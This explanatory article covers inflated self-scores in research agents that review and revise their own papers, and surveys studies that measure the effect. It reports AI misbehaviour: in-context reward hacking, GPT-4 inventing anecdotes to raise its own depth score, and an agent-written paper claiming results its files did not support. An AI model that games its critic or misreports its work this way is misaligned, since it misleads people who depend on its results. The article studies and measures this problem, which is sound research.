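# Inflated self-evaluation when research agents critique and revise their own work

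## How does a research agent review and revise its own work?

A research agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out research with little or no human help. It may propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and write up the results as a conference-style paper. Many research agents also review their own drafts. The agent reads a draft as a referee would, comments on it and scores it, then revises it to address the comments and scores it again. It repeats this until the score is high enough or it reaches its limit on attempts. Self-evaluation is inflated when the score rises more than the work improves.

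*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a language model running in a loop, where it observes its files and tools, chooses an action, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. The harness is everything around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the rules for when to stop. A prompt is the text that the harness gives the model, and the context is all the text the model has available when it writes its next word. A session is one continuous conversation, in which earlier turns stay in the context. A new session starts with only whatever files and instructions the harness passes on.

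### One model under two prompts

The same model can write a draft and critique it. The harness first prompts the model to write a paper from certain notes and results, and later prompts it to referee and grade that paper. The model's weights, the numerical parameters fixed by training, are identical in both cases, and only the text in the context differs. The self-score is the number the model gives its own draft when acting as critic.

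*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such prompts. It describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript. The prompt for generating ideas tells the model it is an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish". The prompt for reviewing tells the model it is a researcher refereeing for a prestigious venue and includes the reviewer guidelines of a large conference. The newer version of the system sends these two prompts to different models, but one model can answer both.

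A self-refinement loop puts the two roles in sequence:

1. **Draft.** Under the writing prompt, the model produces a first version.
2. **Critique and score.** Under the reviewing prompt, the model lists the draft's faults and gives a self-score.
3. **Check.** The harness compares the self-score with a threshold. If the score reaches it, or no rounds remain, the loop ends.
4. **Revise.** Under the writing prompt again, the model receives the draft together with the critique and writes a new version.
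5. **Score again.** The new version goes back to step 2.

A round is one critique followed by one revision. At step 3, the gate, the agent may go on only if its score is high enough or it has run out of rounds. Let x be the task, yₜ the draft after t revisions and M the model. The critic outputs a comment and a score, (cₜ, sₜ) = M(review prompt, x, yₜ). The next draft is yₜ₊₁ = M(revise prompt, x, yₜ, cₜ). The loop stops as soon as the score meets the threshold τ (sₜ ≥ τ) or the number of rounds reaches the limit T (t = T). In pure self-review, the same model writes both the critique and the revision.

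Systems differ more in what they put in each role's context than in the steps they follow. The author usually has the draft, the critique and the working files. In manuscript-only review, the critic has only the manuscript, so it cannot compare a table with the results file behind it. In artifact-aware review, the critic also has the code, logs and data and can check the paper against them. A critic with access to these files may still not check them. In *EviGraph* (2026), a research agent that organises its evidence as a graph, the paper reviewer receives the experimental files along with the draft, but it is prompted to look only for weaknesses in the writing and to treat the files as authoritative.

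### The gates in ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduces ResearchArena, a harness for studying what general-purpose coding agents do with light guidance. It shows the whole procedure in a simple form. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code were each given topics in computer science, such as compiler optimization or computer vision, and each agent worked through ideation, experiments and writing. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers in total.

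Each stage ends in files that the agent can review. Ideation produces a research proposal, a structured summary with a testable hypothesis and criteria for success, and a folder of reference papers. The experiment stage adds a plan, code, logs and a results file. In the writing stage, the agent turns all this into a paper, following a guideline that every number must match the experimental output exactly and every reference must exist. At each of the three gates, the agent scores its own output and revises it if the score is below the threshold, for up to three rounds. A paper can therefore go through nine rounds before anyone else reviews it.

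The work in each round differs greatly across the three gates. Revising an idea means rewriting a plan. Revising an experiment can mean running code again, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the longest Claude Code runs, some of them over 40 hours, to revision loops at this gate. By the writing gate the experiments are over, and the agent mostly revises text. Self-refinement itself took only 3 to 8% of the running time, compared with 67 to 83% for experiments, so an agent can repeat the reviewing step while adding little time.

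After the last gate, an automated reviewer from Stanford scores only the manuscript. All three agents then score the paper with read-only access to its files, and two of the human researchers inspect both the paper and the files. These are meant as outside scores, which come from a person or model whose feedback never guided the revision. The agents' peer review only partly fits that definition, because the agent that wrote the paper and passed it through the gates is also one of the three reviewers.

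In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a reviewer agent scores the full manuscript after each round of revision until the score reaches 8 or the rounds run out. Between reviews, a planning agent turns the reviewer's questions into additional experiments, so a revision can add evidence as well as change the wording. If the rounds run out first, ScientistTwo still delivers a final manuscript, so a finished paper from a system like this may not have reached the required score. EviGraph is stricter. If a blocking issue remains at the limit, it returns "Incomplete" and releases no paper.

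### Where the loop came from

The loop predates research agents. Chen and colleagues trace it to two methods from 2023, and the procedure above comes directly from one of them, Self-Refine. In Self-Refine, developed by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, with no further training. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Self-Refine beat direct generation by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. The gains were largest on open-ended tasks such as dialogue replies, where people or another model chose the better of two outputs.

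Self-Refine helped much less on reasoning problems, where an answer is right or wrong. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of it on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. Mean accuracy went from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The worst single result was on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, where DeepSeek-R1 changed 38% of its answers from right to wrong and only 5% from wrong to right. These results call for some caution because Wan and colleagues were testing Self-Refine as a baseline for their own method. None of the tasks resembles a research paper, but a paper does contain claims that are true or false, as well as prose that a reader may prefer in one version or another.

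The AI Scientist, which first appeared in 2024, includes automated review in a complete research pipeline. The model rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and revises the manuscript over several cycles of reflection. An Automated Reviewer then scores the finished paper by writing five independent reviews, which a model acting as a conference area chair merges into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of a real conference. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, the Automated Reviewer erred toward accepting papers, while the human reviewers erred toward rejecting them. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17%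 for the human reviewers. This is a minor problem if the review is only a final grade, but if it decides which papers go forward, many weak ones would get through.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) moves the reviewer into the writing process. The system takes a research idea from a person and produces code and a report. One module edits the report line by line, checks that it still compiles, and scores the drafts with an adapted version of The AI Scientist's reviewer. Three reviewer agents then assess the report, and a "PhD agent" uses their scores to decide whether to finish or return to planning, experiments or interpretation.

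Schmidgall and colleagues also asked ten doctoral students to review 15 papers that the system had written unaided. The automated reviewers gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while the students gave 3.8. This gap was measured at one point in time. A reviewer that was equally lenient toward every draft would also produce it, but that leniency would not by itself make scores rise from round to round.

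### Who the critic is

Writers on research agents use "self-review" for at least three arrangements, and the names of a system's components don't reliably show which one it uses. Agent Laboratory has a PhD agent, a postdoc agent, a professor agent and reviewer agents, but its developers ran the autonomous version with one backend model at a time. To tell the arrangements apart, a reader needs to know whether the author and critic have the same weights and whether they share a context.

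In **self-review within one session**, a model writes a draft and is then asked to review it in the next turn of the same conversation. AutoResearchClaw, an open-source pipeline, can work this way because it keeps one persistent session across all 23 stages when a coding agent serves as its model. The critic then has the project's history in its context, including failed runs and baselines that the author dropped, and could use it to find real faults. The context also includes every justification the author gave for those choices, and the draft appears there as the model's own earlier work.

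When the critic is **the same model in a fresh session**, it has the same weights but none of the earlier session's history. It sees only the draft and any files the harness supplies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) prints a paper-writing prompt that comes close to this. The prompt tells the main agent to have five subagents review the work independently, and to repeat the cycle until a review finds no major issues, with no numerical threshold. It also tells the main agent to use its own judgment about which criticisms are valid and which are major, so the session that has been managing the paper all along still decides whether the paper passes.

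With **a different model as critic**, the weights differ as well. *Auto Review Loop*, an instruction file for Claude Code, assigns the review to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a pass mark of 6 out of 10 and at most four rounds. A second model may well miss different errors than the author model does. Its score is still not independent, because its comments guide the revision and each round can fit the draft more closely to that critic.

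ResearchArena's gates use one of the first two arrangements, since the same agent writes and reviews. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the paper whether the critique runs in the same session as the writing or what score the gates require. Both details would help readers interpret the self-scores.

### Optimization without training

A model can learn to satisfy a critic in an afternoon without any change to its weights. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, and that change persists. A self-refinement loop changes only the draft. The critique is added to the model's context as a description of what would raise the score, and a model that follows instructions well will revise the draft accordingly. The next critique describes what is still missing. This process is a form of optimization because it searches for a draft with a higher self-score.

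In Agent Laboratory's experiment stage, a model scores each program from 0 to 1 for how well the code and its output follow the research plan. After each scored attempt, the prompt explicitly asks the model to reflect on how to increase the score. The harness also keeps a pool of the highest-scoring programs and replaces the weakest, so selection adds to the effect of the feedback. The model's weights never change. Chen and colleagues observe that refined outputs do not persist beyond the episode, although the paper has been saved by then.

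The result depends on what the score measures. If the critic gives more points for running a missing control experiment than for explaining why it was unnecessary, the agent has a reason to run it. If both earn the same points, the explanation takes less work. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for an evaluator with some guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and use "judge" for one without it. The critic in a research loop is a judge, so the agent can revise a draft to satisfy it without improving the research. In-context reward hacking occurs when a loop raises an imperfect score in this way, during a conversation and without training, while the quality behind the score stalls or falls.

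Rising self-scores are easy to find. In *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for empirical economics, the reviewer agent's mean score over 12 runs rose from 4.8 for first drafts to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end. The same agent had also requested the revisions. Some of the 1.5-point rise may reflect better papers, and any remainder is inflation, but we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

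## How can inflation be told apart from real improvement?

Separating inflation from improvement starts with what a score contains. For the draft in round t,

sₜ = qₜ + bₜ + eₜ

Here qₜ is the draft's true quality, in points on the critic's scale. The bias bₜ is how much the critic would overrate that draft on average over many reviews. The noise eₜ is the variation between reviews of the same draft, and it averages zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits a judging model's score in the same way in a study of training. Inflation is broader than reward hacking because it includes cases where quality rises but the score rises more.

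Subtracting the first score from the last gives

s_T − s₀ = (q_T − q₀) + (b_T − b₀) + (e_T − e₀)

If every paper goes through the same number of rounds, the noise averages out over many papers and the expected inflation is b_T − b₀, so constant leniency cancels. A critic that gives every draft two points too many will score a paper of quality 4 at 6 and a revision of quality 5 at 7, which still measures the one-point improvement correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that the three agents in ResearchArena reviewed the same 117 papers and gave mean scores of 2.89 (Codex), 3.95 (Claude Code) and 5.69 (Kimi Code). Replacing Codex with Kimi Code halfway through a loop would add 2.8 points to the measured improvement, while keeping either one throughout would add nothing. Constant leniency does matter when a paper needs a minimum score to pass, because a critic that is two points too generous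 will pass a paper of quality 4 when the threshold is 6.

A critic's bias can change between drafts even if its weights and prompt stay the same, because the bias depends on the draft. Suppose a critic overrates any paper with a long limitations section by one point. If the first draft has no such section and the agent adds one in response to the critique, the bias goes from 0 to 1, and the score rises by one point more than the quality does.

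### What an outside score adds

An outside score has the same parts, oₜ = qₜ + dₜ + uₜ, where dₜ is the outside judge's bias and uₜ its noise. Subtracting the outside gain from the gain in self-score removes quality from the sum and leaves, on average,

(b_T − b₀) − (d_T − d₀)

Subtracting the outside judge's score gain from the critic's gives the critic's drift only if the outside judge's bias stays constant during the revisions. If both give an extra point for a confident abstract, an agent that learns to write confident abstracts gains a point from each. The difference is zero, so the gain looks real even though it is entirely inflation. The subtraction can also overstate inflation. For example, an outside judge who dislikes long papers may mark down a revision for its length even when the extra pages report a control experiment that the paper needed.

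Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on this cancellation in *Rubric Dropout*, a study of training, where the model's weights do change. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another model family, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

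Yang and colleagues rely on the divergence, which a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because a fixed difference in severity could produce it. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change along with the answers (the d_T − d₀ term), so they also looked at the answers themselves. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

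The two judges' scales must also be comparable. Zhang and colleagues compared the Stanford reviewer's scores with those of human referees for 200 human-written conference papers. Accepted papers averaged 1.52 points more than rejected ones on the human scores, but only 0.25 points more on the automated ones. Part of the human gap arises because the conference accepts papers partly on the basis of the human scores. Even so, if a revision lifted a paper from a typical rejection to a typical acceptance, a critic that used the human scale accurately would show a gain of 1.52 points, while the automated reviewer would show 0.25. Subtracting the second gain from the first would count 1.27 points of real improvement as inflation.

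If both judges score the same set of papers, their scores give a rough conversion between the two scales. Without that conversion, the safest evidence of inflation is one judge's scores rising while the other's fall, as in *Rubric Dropout*, because a compressed scale can make a rise look small but can't turn it into a fall.

### A gate where nothing improves

Noise in the review scores averages out only if the number of reviews doesn't depend on those scores. A gate breaks this condition because the loop stops as soon as a score is high enough.

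Suppose a draft has a true quality of 5 and its critic is unbiased. The critic's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 6. The agent's revisions change nothing of substance, so the quality stays at 5. With up to three rounds of revision, as in ResearchArena, the critic can review the draft up to four times, once at the start and once after each revision.

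The draft passes a single review if the noise exceeds 1, which has a probability of 0.159. It fails all four reviews with probability 0.841⁴, or 0.50, so it has about a 50% chance of passing at least one, although its true quality is one point below the threshold.

Passing scores average 5 + φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 6.5, where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the area under the curve to the left of 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports the same excess of 1.53 standard deviations in a related case, where a loop accepts a harmful change because noise made it look helpful.

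The drafts that fail the first review have a mean score of 5 − φ(1)/Φ(1) = 4.7, which is below their true quality of 5 because of noise. The next review has fresh noise, so their mean score rises by 0.3 to 5.0. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme measurement to be closer to the average when measured again. The drafts that fail at first and pass later appear to improve much more, from 4.7 to 6.5. Across all drafts, the mean score is 5.0 at the first review and 5.6 at the last. A table of mean scores before and after the loop would therefore show a gain of 0.6 points even though the drafts did not improve and the reviews were not biased.

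In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers rejected a set of papers, then scored them again after they were revised in response to the reviews. The mean score rose by 0.30 points for 22 papers by language models and by 0.36 points for 35 papers by people. Both rises were statistically significant, but a significance test only rules out chance variation around zero. Part of each rise could still be regression to the mean, because low-scoring papers tend to score higher when they are scored again.

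The size of the effect in practice depends on how noisy the critic is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each and found a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between repeats. With that value in the worked example, the chance of a false pass falls from 50% to 18%. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat questions gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero doesn't necessarily fix this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) ran a judge three times on unchanged outputs at temperature 0 and got three identical scores in 68.6% of cases.

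Averaging several reviews reduces the noise but not the bias. If the critic in the example reviewed the draft five times at each attempt and used the mean, the standard deviation would fall to 0.45 and the chance of a false pass to about 5%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that models gave fairly consistent scores that were wrong in a direction that depended on the judge, so repeating the review did not correct the error.

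### Choosing the best of several versions

Some agents keep several versions and submit the one with the highest score. If five versions are equally good and the critic scores each once, the highest score will on average exceed their true quality by 1.16 standard deviations of the critic's noise. In the example, the chosen draft would score about 6.2 although its true quality is 5. This excess, which statisticians call the winner's curse, grows with the number of versions and reaches 1.77 standard deviations for 16.

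Hu and Tang measured inflation on tasks where quality is clearly defined. In their loops, a Qwen model rewrote its own instructions for a task such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small, reused set of test questions. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the small set, the loop's final score exceeded the accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a set of banking queries, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while accuracy on unseen questions ended 0.6 points below the start.

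Fixed rules, not a judging model, marked every answer in these experiments, and the error came from choosing repeatedly on a small sample. A research agent that keeps the best of many experimental runs has the same problem even if its metric is objective. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the effect on model leaderboards, found that resampling can correct the winner's score but that near-tied models remain hard to rank. An agent with five similar drafts may likewise find that its best score is too high but still be unable to tell which draft is best.

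### What each yardstick can miss

Quality itself is not directly observable, so every measurement of inflation needs a stand-in for it. Four are available.

| Yardstick | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Whether informed readers prefer the revision | False numbers behind convincing prose; small gains that disappear in disagreement between raters |
| Another model's ratings | Whether the gain carries over to a judge that did not guide the revision | Tastes that it shares with the critic; the order of similar versions |
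| Artifact checks | Whether the paper matches its code, logs and data | Whether the question matters; earlier work that the paper ignores |
| Executable tests | Whether the output meets a fixed criterion | Anything outside the criterion |

People may reward polish too. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a model edited papers over ten rounds of automated review and was told not to make profound changes to the content. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. Noise alone would produce about as many rises as falls, so the extra rises need another explanation. *Review Arcade* leaves open whether the edits improved the papers or gamed the automated reviewer, and notes that the answer depends partly on how much we trust human reviewers to see past surface improvements.

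A second model can seem accurate as a judge and still be poor at measuring inflation. Its accuracy is usually tested by how well it ranks different items, but measuring inflation requires it to rank versions of the same item. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt, of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that scores all four the same can only pick at random, which gives an average quality of 0.74. Its scores can still correlate well with quality over a whole dataset if it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. A judge from a different model family isn't necessarily better at telling versions apart. When Kim had OpenAI and Anthropic models choose among a Google model's successive attempts at the same table, their choices were not reliably better than random.

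One ResearchArena paper, about compiler optimization, claimed results on 87 benchmarks, but an artifact check found that its files supported only 20. The strict grading protocol in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), the paper on the pipeline of that name, requires every number to trace back to a saved file and has the reviewer read the code instead of trusting its labels. Reading the code exposes, for instance, a method that is supposed to estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network but whose code disables the switching. However, a paper can match its files and still be poor research. Another ResearchArena paper closely resembled an existing study that it neither cited nor compared itself with, and checking its results files would not reveal that.

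Executable tests don't depend on the judge's taste, but they do depend on the test designer's conventions. Kim's agents turned images of tables into HTML, and a program compared the result with a reference version. The judge often objected to the reference's layout of section labels, and when the agent followed the judge's advice, the program scored the result lower. Some of those revisions may have been just as useful to a reader. Few parts of a research paper have a reference version, so tests can cover the code and some of the calculations but not the argument.

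### A design that would measure inflation

The researchers would save every version of each paper with its files, including the versions that the loop discarded. Outside judges would then score all the versions blind and in random order, without knowing which round each came from. This procedure could follow Pan, He and colleagues (2024), who shuffled all the essays from their loops, assigned three people to rate each one, and let nobody rate two versions of the same essay. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, their paper, defines reward hacking as a divergence between the evaluator's scores and human ones. Among systems that revise whole research papers, *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had an outside reviewer score every saved version in one of its three conditions.

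The design also needs a control in which the unedited first draft goes back to the same critic, under the same gate and for the same number of attempts. Any rise in its score comes from noise and the stopping rule. If revisions are normally labeled as revisions when the critic reads them, the unedited draft should carry the same label, so that the control also measures any rise caused by the label alone.

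A second control would change only the wording. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses one model to reword scientific sentences without changing the claim or its scope, and a model from another family to check that the facts are the same. If the reworded sentence scores higher but is no clearer, the higher score reflects bias towards the wording. When the substance does change, human annotators label the direction of the change, because with labels from a model, the test would measure agreement between two models.

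After the loop ends, the critic reviews the first and last drafts several more times. These fresh scores are free of selection effects because they were not used to make any decisions. For example, if the score rose by 1.5 points during the loop, the last draft might beat the first by only 1.0 point in the fresh reviews and by 0.4 points when the blind outside judges score both on a matched scale. Noise and selection would then account for 0.5 points of the original rise, drift in the critic's bias for 0.6, and real improvement for 0.4, provided the outside judges' own bias did not change between drafts.

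Hu and Tang tested a similar audit by scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused questions. The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but the remaining error was still as large as a typical gain. Single papers would be just as hard to assess. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two judges' gains on one paper depends on four scores and has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over twelve papers, the number of runs in HLER, would give a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 60 papers, or fewer with several reviews of each version.

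Kim's table study comes close to this design in a narrower task. A program outside the loop scored all eight versions of each table, and a separate control replaced the judge's comments with a general instruction to improve. On 476 tables from financial reports, the mean score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the loop. On the 99 tables that finished both runs, the control's score fell just as much, which suggests that bad feedback did not cause the drop. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used a similar control in a test of instruction following, also scored by a program, and found that feedback did harm when the judge could not see the instructions. That feedback lowered the share of satisfied constraints from 84% to 70%, while only telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

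## What have controlled studies of self-refinement found?

In 2024, Pan and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare a model's scores for its own revisions with human scores under the same rubric. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised college application essays in response to their own criticism, and paid human raters scored every version. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment can show that inflation occurs but not how common it is today.

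### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays from 2019, before language models could plausibly have written them. The author and the critic were the same model under different prompts. Both received a rubric with four items: style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation). In each round, the critic scored the essay out of 10 on each item and overall, and wrote comments. The author then rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original. There was no score threshold for stopping, so no run ended early because of a score that was high by chance.

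The researchers also varied whether the author and the critic each received one or three previous rounds of the exchange. The four combinations gave 92 runs per model, with 460 revised essays.

The 23 human raters had humanities degrees or taught humanities, and each first rated trial essays of known quality. Three raters scored each essay. Pan and colleagues also collected scores from an "offline judge", which was the same model with the same rubric. It received one essay at a time with none of the earlier exchange, and its comments never reached the author.

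GPT-3.5's self-scores for the original essays were close to the human scores. Over the rounds, the self-scores rose and then leveled off far above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, whose human scores lagged behind its self-scores in the middle rounds but were rising by the end. A more capable model may be less prone to inflation, but a comparison of two models can't establish that, and Pan and colleagues leave the question to later work.

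With GPT-3.5, conventions was the only item on which human scores and self-scores both kept rising. On the other items, human scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. A plausible reason is that grammar mistakes are easy to find and correcting them rarely makes an essay worse, while feedback such as "more depth" gives little guidance on what to change.

The paper prints two runs in full, and they show details that the averages don't. One began with a short essay of advice about happiness. Acting as critic, GPT-4 asked for personal anecdotes. Then, as author, it added one about a hard semester at college and another about a friend named Lisa, neither of which was in the original essay. The depth score rose from 6 to 10 in three revisions. GPT-4 had invented the anecdotes, but a human rater who read only one version couldn't have known that, so even the human scores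 may be too high for such essays.

In the other run, GPT-3.5's third critique contained praise but no suggestions, and the author returned the essay unchanged. The critic then scored the same text again and lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

### Do the author and the critic make the same mistakes?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and critic roles share blind spots because they share weights. When the author makes a change that it wrongly treats as an improvement, the critic makes the same mistake, and over several rounds the essay becomes one that both overrate.

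Their own offline judge is evidence against the simplest version of this account. Let b(y, h) be the critic's bias for draft y when its context contains the history h, and let ∅ stand for an empty history. The growth in bias over the loop then has two parts:

b(y_T, h_T) − b(y₀, ∅) = [b(y_T, ∅) − b(y₀, ∅)] + [b(y_T, h_T) − b(y_T, ∅)]

The first bracket is the change in bias due to the text alone, and the second is what the history adds to the final text's score. The offline judge measures the first bracket, which must have been small because the judge's scores stayed near the human ones. The judge had the same weights as the critic, so if shared weights were enough to produce the inflation, it would have overrated the late essays too. Most of GPT-3.5's inflation therefore depended on what was in the critic's context.

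Training can produce text that misleads a judge regardless of the judge's context. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model was trained on school mathematics with its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers it passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. A Qwen model then judged the answers from two of those runs, and the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 35% to over 60%. Five rounds of revision may apply too little pressure to produce such text.

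Pan and colleagues also propose that a shared history makes the two roles more alike, because the instructions that distinguish them become a smaller part of each context. With GPT-3.5, the gap between self-scores and human scores was clear when both roles received one previous round and larger when both received three. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one role received one round and the other received three. The amount of context can't explain this, because the mismatched settings contain more text than the setting with one round each.

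This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a significant gap in one setting and a nonsignificant gap in the other don't show that the two gaps differ. The paper reports no direct test of the difference, and each setting had only 23 runs. It is also unclear why a critic with three rounds of history would score accurately when the author has received one round of history but generously when the author has received three.

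The critic's earlier scores, which are part of the history, may also influence its later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested this with eight models on 20 fixed texts. In one condition, the prompt labeled the text as a revision and included a made-up earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of the eight models scored the same text lower than they did without the label and score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

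A visible low score therefore lowers the next score, which would slow a rise in scores rather than cause one. The same mechanism might help explain why GPT-3.5's self-scores stayed high while human scores fell, since the visible scores were already high by then. This is a guess, because Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high earlier scores.

Old drafts can also affect the model writing the revision. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, declined over rounds of refinement because errors in earlier attempts carried over into later ones. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy steadily. An effect like this could lower the human scores in an essay loop, but it would not raise the self-scores.

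The critic may also raise scores because a revision follows its advice. In the GPT-3.5 run about a school choral speaking team, the critic first said the essay had too little sensory description. The revision mostly reworded the same scenes, for example by changing an aching head to "a throbbing headache". The critic then raised the score for detail from 5 to 8 and praised the vivid sensory descriptions. One run proves little, but this explanation is consistent with the offline judge's behavior, because that judge never saw the advice and so couldn't reward the essay for following it. Self-attribution bias fits less well here, because the critic's prompt presented the essay as a college student's work.

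### Bias that grows without a long history

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found growing bias in a loop where the model received only the latest output or the latest feedback at each step, so the critic could not see the earlier exchange. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote text that included about 30 given words, and worked on competition mathematics problems.

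Their first statistic is the critic's bias, as defined earlier, averaged over n outputs:

Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here E[θ̂ᵢ] is the model's expected score for its output i, and θᵢ is the output's true quality.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so Xu and colleagues added a second statistic, distance skewness. For scoring errors x₁, …, xₙ and a center γ, it is

dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

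With γ = 0, distance skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if every error is the same nonzero number. Suppose a critic underrates three translations by one point each and overrates a fourth by three points. Its bias is zero, but its distance skewness is 1 − 24/36, or about 0.33.

Translations are scored from −25 to 0, with one point subtracted for a minor error and five for a major one. Most of the "true" scores came from a program that compares each translation with a reference version. A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations per model before and after ten rounds of refinement. The student's average scores barely changed, while the models' scores for their own translations approached zero, a perfect score.

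| Model | Human score, first draft | Human score, after ten rounds | Self-score, first draft | Self-score, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo overrated its first drafts by almost 20 points, by far the most of the three models, yet it showed the least inflation. Its self-score started so close to the maximum that it could rise by only 2.6 points. Gemini's self-score rose by 8.2 points while the human score fell by 1.0.

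One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4's translation said that rats had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but didn't correct the error about diabetes. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 raised its score to a perfect 0.

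Part of this growth may come from the rule for accepting revisions. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if its self-score was higher than the previous version's, so a recorded score could never fall. Even if quality stayed constant, the highest of 11 scores would exceed the true quality by an average of 1.59 standard deviations of the critic's noise, an effect known as the winner's curse. A separate experiment in the same paper tested selection without critique or revision. Three of the models produced several translations of each sentence and picked the one they judged best. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 points with 32.

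This rule may help explain why Xu and colleagues found inflation without a long history, while Pan and colleagues' offline judge showed almost none. The tasks also differ. A model that knows little Yoruba may be unable to tell that its translation is wrong, even with a fresh context. GPT-3.5, however, could judge an English essay about as well as the human raters did. Research papers probably contain both faults that a critic might recognize, such as a vague introduction, and faults that it lacks the knowledge to notice, such as a flawed proof.

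Revision brought some real gains. On a task that required using all the given words, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, although its own estimate of its success rose much faster. Translations became more fluent by an automatic measure, but not more accurate.

Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. All three rated the paraphrases too generously compared with their ratings of the originals, and the reference-based scores fell. This suggests that the models favor their own style.

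Larger model size and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model stopped growing after the fifth round, while that of the 7-billion and 13-billion versions kept growing. In the feedback test, a separate model with access to the reference translation gave the translating model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. All three commercial models then improved over the rounds. In one example, GPT-4's translation changed from describing diabetic rats to describing mice that had recovered.

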